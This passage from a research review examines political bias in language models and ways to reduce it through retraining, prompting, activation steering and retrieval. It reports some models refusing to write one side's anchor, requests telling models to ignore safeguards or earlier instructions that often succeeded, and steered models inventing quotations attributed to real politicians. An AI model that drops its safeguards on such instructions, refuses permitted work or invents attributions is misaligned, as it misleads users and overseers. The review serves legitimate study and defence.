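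On reworded versions of questions from the training data, every method exaggerated the imbalance in the data. The models also shifted on questions outside the training set, though less. The exaggeration was weakest when GRPO was the last training stage, and it largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although their answers still followed the mixture in the data. If the same thing happens in commercial training, a modest tilt in the data could become a larger one in the model. Ceron and colleagues found that the example dialogues used to train OLMo 3 contained significantly stronger stances on five of eight policy issues than the pooled pretraining text of OLMo 3 and two other models.

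Liu and colleagues then tried to undo the leans they had created in Llama 3.1 8B, starting from eleven versions with agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT centred all of them when 40% to 60% of the new answers were Democratic. DPO on a balanced set left the models close to where they had started, as the formula suggests, and a model with an extreme lean needed a clear majority of opposing answers. In sequences that included GRPO, some of the starting models stayed off-centre whatever the mixture of answers.

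SFT therefore gave the most predictable control, but it was also among the methods that exaggerated imbalances most, so a small error in the mixture could produce a new lean. A score of 0.5 is also a limited success, because a model can reach it by giving the Democratic answer on guns and the Republican answer on taxes, without giving a balanced answer to either question.

### Rewarding symmetry and substance together

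Political Consistency Training targets how a model treats each side rather than how often it agrees with them. Phan and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, built it around the two scores from their paired-prompt test. That test has 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects. The model must describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, with each request put in five wordings, for a total of 1,000 paired requests.

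The rhetoric score compares the two answers in a pair. A judge model looks for 38 techniques, such as hedging one side's facts but not the other's, and marks the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The helpfulness score rates each answer alone, by whether it does what the user asked and gives specific supporting evidence.

Rewarding only the rhetoric score would encourage a model to hedge on everything, while rewarding only helpfulness would encourage it to agree uncritically with whatever stance the prompt requests. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, came close to uniform hedging, with 48.6% on rhetoric and only 24.4% on helpfulness. Mistral Medium 3.5 was nearer to uncritical agreement, with 82.9% on helpfulness and 31.1% on rhetoric.

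A language model picked about 500 topics with a clear left-right dimension from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, and these were the basis for two sets of 500 training prompts. One set contained one-sided requests, such as "Tell me how bad strict abortion bans are for women's health". For these, the reward depended only on helpfulness and ranged from −4 for gibberish to +2 for an answer that took a position, gave evidence and dealt with strong counterarguments. A refusal scored −2.

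The other set asked open questions of the form "Tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two "anchor" answers in advance, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. A judge placed the new answer on a scale from 1 (as slanted as the left anchor) to 5 (as slanted as the right anchor) and also rated its substance from 0 to 2. The reward for these prompts was the product of the two:

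| Answer to an open question | Points for balance | Points for substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a reasoned conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted, with a reasoned conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, with an empty conclusion | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with a reasoned conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced, but only a list of facts | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Because the points for balance and substance are multiplied, a balanced answer with no substance earns nothing. If the points were added, the list of facts would earn 4, the same as a substantive but strongly slanted answer and only 3 less than the best possible answer.

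Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on both sets together using GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Despite the method's name, neither reward compares answers about opposing subjects. Any symmetry between answers about subjects such as socialism and capitalism has to come from training each answer toward the same standard.

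### What the training changed

The table compares the trained model with the original and with commercial models, most of which now have successors. Even-handedness is a separate test, made by Anthropic, of whether a model helps equally with opposing requests. Its wording differs substantially from that of the training prompts. The policy axis runs from Democratic (negative) to Republican (positive). A dash means the paper gives no result.

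| Model | Rhetoric | Helpfulness | Even-handedness | Policy axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% | −8.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% | – |
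| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% | +3.0 |

A small open model overtook much larger commercial ones after training on about 1,000 prompts, but its rhetoric was still far from symmetric. If slight bias earns half credit, a score of 61.5% could mean that 23% of pairs showed no bias and the other 77% showed slight bias.

Two of the test's five wordings begin "Tell me how good" or "Tell me how bad", as the training requests do, and helpfulness rose most on those two, from 33.4% to 95.0% on the plainer one. Rhetoric improved by more than 30 points on every wording, however, so the model had not simply learned one format. Grok 4.1 Fast had more symmetric rhetoric than the trained model when asked to write a paragraph (70.0% against 64.8%) or to argue a case (71.0% against 60.5%), but it scored 18.0% on the plain "Tell me how" wording. The trained model's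 advantage is largely that it is more consistent across wordings. Its gain on the even-handedness test is better evidence that the effect generalises.

Phan and colleagues tested overt policy preferences separately. They had each model choose repeatedly between American policy proposals from a set of 136, and placed the results on an axis derived from the simulated preferences of 38 politicians and party platforms. Llama 3.3 70B simulated the politicians, so the positions are approximate. Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the middle but still clearly left of it. A model can evidently learn to discuss both sides in much the same way while still preferring one side's policies, and a forced-choice test would probably still show a left lean.

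The training also changed the model's results on a test that had little to do with rhetoric. Phan and colleagues used a series of trade-offs to estimate how many lives from one group the model treated as equal to a given number from another. Across political orientations, the typical departure from equality shrank from a factor of about 28 to about 5. Departures also shrank for race and religion, and to a lesser extent for public figures.

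Phan and colleagues say that the method preserves helpfulness, but their evidence concerns political requests. They report no standard tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge, so we don't know whether the method weakens the model's other abilities. Liu and colleagues ran eight general benchmarks on their models. Training sometimes changed performance, but performance did not vary systematically with the political mixture.

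### Who sets the midpoint

The method defines balance as the point halfway between two machine-written answers, a left anchor and a right anchor. If the left anchor is mild and the right anchor is strong, that point lies too far to the right, and the trained model learns to treat it as neutral. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they used another language model to audit anchor pairs from the models they considered using. For Gemini, 97.6% of the pairs differed enough to be usable, compared with 44.6% for GPT-5.5, which sometimes refused to write the right-wing version or slanted it to the left. The audit shows only that Gemini's two anchors differ in the requested directions, not that they are equally far from the centre. As a future improvement, Phan and colleagues suggest using anchors that people write and label.

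Language models scored the answers, Gemini during training and GPT-5.5 in the main test, so the trained model could not succeed just by learning Gemini's quirks. The appendix repeats the test with three other judges. The trained model's rhetoric score ranged from 45.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro to 61.5% with GPT-5.5, and it had the best average of the two scores under every judge. The order of the other models was less stable. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek each ranked first among them when acting as the judge, and Mistral ranked first when Claude was the judge. The appendix leaves out Grok 4.1 Fast, the strongest competitor.

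Changing the judge cannot reveal a bias that all the judges share, and most chatbots lean the same way politically. The training and test judges also use the same list of 38 techniques, so the test partly measures how well the model learned the list. Ratings from people with different political views would be a stronger check.

Some of the pairs are poorly matched. One pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism, and a sensible model would not discuss their merits in the same tone. The subjects are mostly American, and every test is a single exchange, so the tests would miss a slant that develops over a conversation. Phan and colleagues accept both limits, but reply that developers could build new pairs for other countries and party systems, and that multi-turn bias needs more advanced tests.

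The reward also reflects one side of the dispute over what neutrality means. An answer that sets out both positions without reaching a conclusion scores little or nothing, because the judges require "a genuine evaluative conclusion", though it can be a qualified one. This discourages evasion, but presenting all reasonable viewpoints without choosing is one of the approximations of neutrality that Fisher and colleagues recommend considering. The judges also reward dates, statistics and quotations without any instruction to check them, so a model with 14 billion parameters and no documents to draw on could score points for invented evidence.

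### When training for truth adds a lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found reason to doubt that training a model toward the political middle is compatible with accuracy. They studied reward models, which score answers and guide much of the reinforcement learning that turns a base model into a chatbot. To test them, they built TwinViews, the set of paired political claims that Kim and colleagues later used for retrieval. Three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on human preferences, all gave higher scores to the left-leaning claims on average.

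Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, and four datasets covering science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model scored left-leaning claims higher than right-leaning ones, and larger models usually leaned further left. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect of size in finished chatbots, which they compared with German parties' positions.

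The political lean appeared even though the researchers had removed political content from the datasets before training. That content had made up only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. The researchers also checked whether false statements and right-leaning claims shared superficial features, such as more negative words. A simple model given only short word sequences reproduced the lean on the dataset of everyday facts but not on the other three, and the cause remained unexplained.

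Phan and colleagues cite this result as a reason to correct models after their main training, because even apparently neutral data can add a political lean. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, uses it to argue against such correction. On this view, training for harmlessness favours values that progressives emphasise, such as avoiding harm and fairness, over loyalty, authority and sanctity. Training for honesty favours expert consensus, which the far right rejects more often on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. A left lean would then be the predictable result of good training, and removing it would make models less honest or more harmful.

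The honesty argument is persuasive for factual disputes, since a model that moved halfway toward a false claim about vaccines would be more centrist but less accurate. But Fulay and colleagues' results by topic fit the argument poorly. If respect for scientific consensus were the main cause of the additional left tilt in models trained on truth, the tilt should have been large for climate change. It was −0.016, too small to distinguish from zero. The largest was for labour unions (−0.182), where most of the disagreement is about interests and values. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred the conservative claims.

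Hagendorff's argument about harmlessness shows that a developer has to choose some values, but not which ones, since another developer could give loyalty or tradition more weight. With Political Consistency Training, scores for usefulness and balance rose together, which counts against a general conflict between the two. But Phan and colleagues did not measure truthfulness, so they have not ruled out the specific conflict that Hagendorff describes.

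*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) suggests another explanation for the lean. It compared reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma models favoured words about love and relationships. The difference persisted when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and it was already present in the pretrained models. Fulay and colleagues used only Pythia models, so their reward models may have inherited a lean from pretraining, with truthfulness training only bringing it out. This explanation is plausible but not established, because Christian and colleagues measured psychological values, not party politics.

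A reward model's apparent lean can also change with the test. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the answers of American survey groups. The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, neither of which is a typically progressive group. The seven included UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, both of which had favoured left-leaning claims in Fulay and colleagues' test.

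The cause of a political lean affects whether a developer can correct it without making the model less accurate. If the lean comes from accurate answers to factual questions, training it away makes the model worse. If it comes from pretraining or from accidental patterns in the data, a correction need not reduce accuracy. The safest course is to balance only contested values and framing, not settled facts. Phan and colleagues say their method does this because it targets only the contested gap between left and right framings, and they told the anchor writer not to make incorrect claims. A developer would still need to measure accuracy before and after the correction, and to repeat the political tests after any later training for honesty.

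### Retraining and retrieved documents

None of these experiments gave the model retrieved documents. They show how training changes the answers a model gives from its weights alone, but not whether retrained models would be more or less influenced by the texts they read. Other researchers have applied DPO to answers written from retrieved news.

The closest evidence on how retraining affects a model's sensitivity to sources comes from Liu and colleagues, who added a sentence attributing the opposing party's answer to some source. Among two-stage models that were neutral after both rounds of training, 21% of the answers they tried to change switched sides. Among models that began with a Democratic lean and became neutral through further training, only 1% did. An instruction to ignore earlier instructions and pick the opposing answer produced a similar gap, 58% against 5%. These figures come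 from a few versions of one small model, and a one-sentence endorsement is much weaker than a document. The results still suggest that two models with the same neutral score can differ greatly in how far a source moves them, so an operator who retrains a model would need to remeasure both its lean and its sensitivity.

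## Experiments with prompts and internal steering

Output-time methods act on each answer as the model produces it, without changing the model's weights. Retraining requires access to those weights and changes every later answer. An operator can add a prompt or request a rewrite even with a closed commercial model. Steering requires access to the model's internal activations, which in practice limits outside researchers to open models.

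### Telling the model to be even-handed

A system prompt is text that an operator places before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt, which includes a passage on political even-handedness. If a user asks for the case for a position, the model should give the best case its defenders would make, attribute it to them, and end with opposing views or disputed evidence. It should refuse only if the position is very extreme. It should also be cautious about sharing opinions on live political disputes, and treat provocatively worded questions as sincere.

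Claude's website adds this prompt to every conversation, but the programming interface for developers does not, so Phan and colleagues could test Claude Opus 4.7 with and without it. They used the paired-prompt test they had built to evaluate Political Consistency Training. The prompt raised the score for symmetric rhetoric from 39.3% to 50.8% and lowered the helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average of the two fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 51.6%.

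Some of this trade-off follows from the scoring, because the judge marks an answer down for extensive counterargument and the prompt tells the model to add opposing views. Adding them makes the answer worse for a user who wants a one-sided speech, but may make it better for one who wants to understand the issue. The experiment tested only one prompt on one model, so it does not rule out a prompt that improves both scores.

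Small models may not move in the direction a prompt specifies. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models personas with an explicit left-libertarian ideology. All models with at least 70 billion parameters moved toward that corner of the Political Compass, but three of the four with seven or eight billion moved right on economics.

### Resisting a request for slant

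*Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (August 2026) tests whether models can summarise a debate fairly when the user's prompt pushes them toward one side. The researchers gave five open models transcripts of 100 videos of congressional proceedings, averaging 1,147 words each, and asked for 100-word summaries. One prompt was neutral, and the others contained liberal phrases such as "systemic oppression" or conservative ones such as "traditional American values".

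A larger model, Qwen3 32B, gave each summary four separate scores from 1 to 5 for sticking to facts in the transcript, covering the main topics, reading coherently and not endorsing a side. The researchers also compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Model and prompt | Factual accuracy | Coverage | Coherence | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, neutral | 4.87 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.66 |
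| Llama 3 8B, liberal | 1.93 | 2.06 | 1.83 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, conservative | 1.87 | 2.12 | 1.91 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, neutral | 4.90 | 4.00 | 4.10 | 4.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, liberal | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, conservative | 2.20 | 2.90 | 2.70 | 2.00 |

The slanted prompts lowered all four scores, so the summaries became less accurate and less complete as well as more partisan. Neutrality fell sharply in both models, but the larger one scored higher on every quality under both slanted prompts. The paper nevertheless concludes that size makes no difference. All the paper's scores are whole tenths, so they may be rounded or come from as few as ten summaries.

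The researchers then compared several defences. One was a guard prompt that told the model to set aside the ideology in the request and reason in four steps: identify the policy, list the arguments for and against it, plan a neutral opening, and state that the summary will be neutral. Another used DPO to train the model to prefer unbiased summaries, so it needed no guard prompt.

In the third defence, self-correction, the model writes a draft, audits it for loaded language, partisan framing and deference to the user's views, and then rewrites it using the audit and the transcript. The researchers tested this on harder requests, which told the model to ignore its safeguards. The models' own safety training blocked only about 7% of these requests. The table gives neutrality scores, and its last column averages the five models.

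| Condition | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Phi-4 mini | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3.5 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 4.66 | 4.60 | 3.64 | 3.85 | 4.47 | 4.24 |
| Slanted request, no defence | 1.20 | 1.66 | 2.46 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 1.72 |
| Slanted request, guard prompt | 4.57 | 4.30 | 3.85 | 3.20 | 4.86 | 4.16 |
| Slanted request, DPO | 4.37 | 4.08 | 4.29 | 4.08 | 3.08 | 3.98 |
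| Harder request, first draft | 2.65 | 1.14 | 3.95 | 1.00 | 3.59 | 2.47 |
| Same, after self-correction | 4.62 | 4.34 | 4.57 | 4.46 | 4.44 | 4.49 |
| Harder request, first draft with guard prompt | 3.25 | 3.34 | 4.04 | 3.36 | 3.34 | 3.47 |
| Same, after self-correction | 4.49 | 4.54 | 4.50 | 4.75 | 4.54 | 4.56 |

On average, the guard prompt did slightly better than DPO and needed no training. But DPO was clearly better for Ministral, and the guard prompt was clearly better for Qwen, so an operator would have to test both. Self-correction gave the most consistent results but required three model calls per summary. The guard prompt adds some text to a single call, and DPO adds nothing after training. The paper reports no running times.

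Self-correction, through an audit and rewrite, added about 1.1 points with the guard prompt (from 3.47 to 4.56) and 2.0 without it. The abstract reports a rise from 2.14 to 4.56, but the table does not support that starting point, as summaries without a defence averaged 1.72.

The paper reports only neutrality scores for the guard prompt and DPO, so these methods may have made summaries neutral by making them vague. One language model produced all the scores, and no human checked them. The defences also override what the user asked for, which suits a public archive of debates but not a speechwriter who openly wants one side's case.

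### Rewriting a finished answer

Self-correction, in which a model edits slant out of text it has already written, can be risky because biased wording often carries information. Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing*, asked three chatbots to rewrite 50 biased sentences from American news without changing their meaning. They compared the chatbots with T5, an older model they had trained on Wikipedia editors' neutrality corrections. Professional news editors graded every rewrite from 1 to 3 on five criteria. The table shows how often each model earned the top grade.

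| Criterion | T5 | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the bias | 34% | 86% | 84% | 62% |
| Kept the facts | 78% | 16% | 38% | 24% |
| Kept the meaning | 82% | 26% | 32% | 26% |
| Correct grammar | 46% | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| Kept the author's style | 78% | 10% | 2% | 8% |

The chatbots removed far more bias than T5 but did much more damage to the facts, meaning and style. One original sentence reported that President Trump had let states reject refugees, and that most officials had "blind-sided" the administration by accepting them. GPT-4 wrote that most officials "have chosen to accept refugees", which removed the loaded verb but also the fact that the administration was surprised. Schlicht and colleagues mark part of the rewrite as factually incorrect. Llama 2 sometimes added details from memory. For example, it changed "Wilkens" to "Judge Wilkens". That detail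 was correct, but a model could add a false one in the same way.

The chatbots were also poor at detecting the damage. When Schlicht and colleagues had them grade the rewrites, the chatbots' agreement with the editors never exceeded 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They gave high marks for preserving facts where the editors gave low ones. This limits self-correction, because a model cannot repair errors it fails to detect.

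These chatbots are now several generations old, and the August 2026 results are more encouraging. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, the corrected summaries scored close to neutral-prompt summaries on all four qualities, including factual accuracy. One likely reason is that the model could consult the transcript while rewriting, whereas the news experiment supplied only the biased sentence. But a language model graded the summaries, and the editors' experiment shows why its scores are weak evidence that the rewrites kept the facts. A system that answers from retrieved documents could also give those documents to the model that rewrites its answers, and people could check a sample of the rewrites against them.

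### How a steering vector works

Steering acts earlier, before the model produces its output. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. If activations for left-leaning and right-leaning text differ in a consistent direction, moving an activation along that direction should change the political leaning of the text the model then generates.

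To find the direction, a researcher collects contrasting statements, for example that a higher minimum wage lifts families out of poverty and that it destroys jobs. The model reads all of them while software records the activations at a chosen layer. The simplest steering vector is the average activation for one side minus the average for the other. Alternatively, the researcher trains a classifier to tell the two sides apart and uses its weights as the direction. After scaling the vector to a length of 1, software adds a multiple of it to the activation while the model writes:

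h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The remaining layers then process the altered activation.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Left-leaning statements average (1, 1) and right-leaning ones (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). An activation's position along v is the sum of its numbers multiplied by the matching numbers in v. The left average is at 1.4, the right average at 6.4 and the halfway point at 3.9. If the model is about to answer from an activation of (0.5, 2), its position is 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9, close to the left average. With α at 2, steering adds (1.2, 1.6) and gives (1.7, 3.6), which is at the halfway point, 3.9.

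Another technique, ablation, subtracts the activation's whole component along v. In this example, that leaves a position of 0, which is further left than the average left-leaning statement. Ablating a political direction therefore does not necessarily make an activation neutral.

### Evidence for a political direction

The method depends on models representing politics roughly linearly. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested this on three seven-billion-parameter models. They prompted each model to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians and recorded the activations of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They then used linear regression on these activations to predict each politician's position on a standard liberal–conservative scale derived from votes in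 Congress.

For politicians left out of the fitting, predictions from the best single heads had rank correlations of about 0.85 with the politicians' real positions. Non-linear predictors did no better overall. Predictors fitted to politicians also tracked the slant of news outlets, with a correlation of about 0.80 for Llama 2. This suggests that the heads represent a more general political scale, rather than only facts about the famous people named in the prompts. Changing the activations of these heads moved the models' answers in a liberal or conservative direction. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also shifted models' stances in several languages by altering attention heads.

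Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to look for the political direction in Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier's direction at layer 18 correctly ranked a random pair of tweets, one Republican and one Democratic, 94.5% of the time. The difference between the party averages did so only 71.5% of the time, so the simplest method can miss much of the political signal. A classifier does better because it can discount variation unrelated to party.

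Tam then steered the model on 150 political prompts. One prompt was a sentence about raising the minimum wage to $15. When steered left, the model completed it by citing an Economic Policy Institute study with gains for about 41 million workers. When steered right, it cited a Cato Institute study with a cost of about $1,200 per family. With the direction removed, it mentioned both benefits for low-paid workers and possible job losses. This is good evidence that the direction influences the model's writing, although the paper only shows selected completions and doesn't score all of them.

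### Steering questionnaire answers toward the centre

Moving a model left or right is easier than making it balanced. In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) tried to reduce bias in two models with seven billion parameters, one from Mistral and one from DeepSeek. They turned statements from the Political Compass Test, in English, Urdu and Punjabi, into opposed pairs on economic and social issues. They then trained a classifier on the activations at each of five layers and used its weights as a steering vector.

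They compared two ways of applying these vectors. A single-layer vector acts only at the layer it came from. An ensemble combines all five vectors, giving more weight to those that separated the two sides better, and adds the result at all five layers. In the main comparison, the ensemble cut social bias by 50% but economic bias by less than 5%, while single-layer vectors cut economic bias by up to 30% but social bias by less than 5%. The paper's closing discussion gives the ensemble's largest reduction in social bias as 60%. Both methods worked best at a strength of 1, and stronger steering reduced the benefit.

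The models started with opposite leans in Urdu. Mistral's economic score fell from 2.5 to 0 and its social score from 1.23 to 0.5. DeepSeek's economic score rose from −1.0 to 0 and its social score from −1.23 to 0.2, slightly past the centre. Overall answer quality stayed at about 0.85–0.9 out of 1 in Urdu and Punjabi, but the ensemble lowered it for Mistral and for economic prompts in Punjabi.

The percentages come from crude measurements, largely keyword counts. Words such as "rights", "justice" and "equality" count as progressive, and words such as "traditional", "moral" and "stability" count as conservative. The score is the difference between the two counts, divided by their total. An answer in favor of gun rights could therefore score as fully progressive, while a strongly partisan answer with none of the listed words would score zero. The quality score is based on length, variety of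 vocabulary and grammar, so a fluent but false answer could get full marks.

A fixed push can also overcorrect answers that were already balanced. In a follow-up, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, vary the strength with the model's confidence:

γ = γ_max × (1 − u)

Here γ_max is the maximum strength and u measures uncertainty about the next token, from 0 (certain) to 1 (all options equally likely). In a simplified case with two possible tokens, an even split gives u = 1 and no steering. A 90% to 10% split gives u of about 0.47, so steering runs at 53% of its maximum. The method also rotates the activations for each language to match the English ones, so that one vector works for all of them. It reduced bias more in DeepSeek than in Mistral. But confidence is an imperfect sign of bias, because a model can be just as certain about a date or the next word of a common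 phrase, and this rule would steer most strongly there too.

### Side effects and failures

Steering does not always move an answer in the intended direction. When Tam steered the model left and right on repealing Obamacare, it opposed repeal both times, citing a Democratic senator in one case and medical associations in the other. The effect looked reversed on adding seats to the Supreme Court, where steering left produced a warning against expansion and steering right produced an argument that expansion would be constitutional. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines unreliability as a general problem and searches for geometric properties that predict it.

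Removing the direction did not reliably produce neutral text either. The model wrote a plain biography of Bernie Sanders, but its completion about Medicare for All still criticised the policy from the right, and its completion about Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that the model's lean may be spread across its weights, that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removed. Another possibility, illustrated by the two-dimensional example, is that zero on this direction is not the political midpoint.

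The most serious side effect was that the model invented evidence. Even at the lowest strength, steering to the right led the model to attribute a quotation about tax increases to a real Republican congressman. Other completions attributed statements to Barack Obama and well-known doctors. Tam could not trace the statements to anything these people had said. The names usually suited the political direction, which makes the inventions more believable. The model also fabricated statements when Tam removed the direction, so steering toward neutrality also carries this risk.

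Political steering can also affect answers to questions that aren't openly political. When asked where to move in the United States, the model recommended cities such as Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its advice on home energy barely changed. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme spillover outside politics, in which vectors from one narrow task made models behave harmfully in unrelated areas. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues warn that a vector for a single political axis can mix distinct concepts, so steering a model's views on economics might also change its views on authority.

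In *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation*, Dubey (2025) used differences between average activations to steer GPT-2 Large, a much older model, away from stereotypes. Classifiers distinguished biased from neutral statements with near-perfect accuracy at some layers, but steering could still spoil the writing. One steered completion of "Women are not suitable for" began "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be". This is less obviously sexist, but only because it makes little sense.

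Better questionnaire scores may not carry over to essays or conversations. *Steering Towards Fairness* used the Political Compass Test both to build its vectors and to test them, with answers of at most 100 tokens. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* cautions that the questionnaire does not capture open-ended political expression. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem say that their intervention may weaken over longer answers. A convincing test would steer a model with these vectors and have people judge its full-length writing on subjects the questionnaire does not cover.

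### Limiting the collateral change

Some side effects occur because moving an activation along one direction also moves it along others. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the first number also tracks how formal the text is. Adding (1.2, 1.6) raises formality by 1.2. Adding (0, 2.5) instead reaches the same political position, because 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, but leaves formality unchanged. The second shift is less disruptive even though it is longer (2.5 rather than 2).

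Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this idea into a method called COAST. For an original activation h and a steered activation x, they define the damage as

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Σ, a matrix computed from the model's activations on general text, penalizes changes along directions that such text uses heavily. COAST searches for the least damaging activation that has the same length as the original and the required alignment with the steering vector. Almost no activations meet both conditions in two dimensions, but a great many do in thousands.

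In Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy on all six general benchmarks fell as damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. At the same level of steering success, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain addition, and it slowed the four tested models by only 0.9–4%. However, much of the benefit may come from keeping the activation's length fixed, since a simpler method that rotates the activation toward the vector without using Σ performed about as well. On Llama 3.1 8B, its average accuracy was 65.95%, compared with 65.70% for COAST.

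Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on whether models refuse unsafe requests, not on politics. COAST might reduce steering's effects on unrelated subjects, but it is less likely to prevent invented quotations. Tam's results suggest that the partisan direction itself links positions to the people who might hold them, so protecting other directions would not remove that link. An operator who steers a political chatbot would still have to check its quotations against real sources.

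## Tests that combine retrieval with training or prompting

A deployed chatbot usually combines retrieval, preference training and a system prompt, and a method that works alone may work differently alongside the others. Few experiments test these methods together on slanted text. The most detailed uses PoliFrameQA, a benchmark that Lai, Zou and colleagues introduced in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*.

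### Slanted facts from balanced sources

PoliFrameQA has 1,907 questions about American political news. Each question comes with three short articles on the same event, one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centre outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, as rated by AllSides, a website that compares news coverage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those that it judged answerable from any one of the three articles. The tested model reads all three articles and writes a single answer. Because the sources are balanced, any tilt in the answer comes from what the model selects.

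To trace that selection, the researchers first had GPT-4o-mini answer each question three times, using one article each time. Another model split these reference answers into atomic facts, or single checkable statements. Facts that appeared in more than one side's answer counted as shared, and the rest counted as one-sided. An automatic detector marked some one-sided facts as biased because their inclusion or emphasis could sway readers, even if they were true. This produced about 47,000 shared facts, 19,200 neutral one-sided facts and 5,200 biased one-sided facts.

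Three measures compare a new answer with these lists:

- coverage = neutral reference facts in the answer / all neutral reference facts
- density = biased reference facts in the answer / all facts in the answer
- share reproduced = one side's biased facts in the answer / all of that side's biased facts

Suppose the reference lists for a question contain 30 neutral facts and four biased ones, of which two come from the left article, one from the right and one from the centre. An answer with 20 facts includes 15 of the neutral ones, one biased fact from the left and the one from the right. Its coverage is 0.5 (15 of 30) and its density is 0.1 (2 of 20). The share of biased facts it reproduces is 0.5 for the left, 1 for the right and 0 for the centre.

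Even with balanced sources, four open models with seven to nine billion parameters reproduced between 48.5% and 61.2% of each side's biased facts. Their coverage ranged from 0.476 to 0.565 and their density from 0.076 to 0.109. GPT-4o-mini scored higher than all four on both measures, but the researchers left it out of the ranking because it had written the reference answers.

An answer can contain slanted facts without leaning to one side if it takes them evenly from left and right. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that models "selectively amplify bias from certain political leanings", but the evidence for this is weak. All four models reproduced a larger share of the right's biased facts than of the centre's, though the gaps were only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points and all four 95% confidence intervals include zero (for Llama 2 7B, −1.3 to +7.5 points). When the researchers generated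 new answers to 100 of the questions with different random seeds, the gap changed sign for two of the three models tested. DeepSeek 7B's gap went from +11.0 points in the main run to −10.1 and −6.1 in the new runs.

The comparison between right and left matters more for political lean but is no clearer. The right's share was 1.0 to 4.4 points higher than the left's in three models and 2.3 points lower in the fourth. The prompt also always listed the articles in the order left, centre, right. Zhao and colleagues found that a document's position changes its influence, so a preference for the last article could look like a preference for the right.

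The labels add more uncertainty. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were biased (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance, or 0.29 by a stricter formula), and the detector agreed with their majority verdicts at 0.45. Lowering the detector's threshold from 0.30 to 0.25 would enlarge the pool of biased facts by about a third. This uncertainty affects the absolute densities more than comparisons between models, because every model is scored with the same labels.

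Yoo and Shin, in *Fair or Framed?*, found a clearer left lean when they had seven models generate 10,850 news articles from political statements in TwinViews. Neutral content was rare even when the supplied opinions were balanced. The models amplified their preferred side when it was in the minority, but otherwise followed the majority. Opinions may leave a model more room to choose a side than news reports do, which would explain why the lean is visible here and not in PoliFrameQA.

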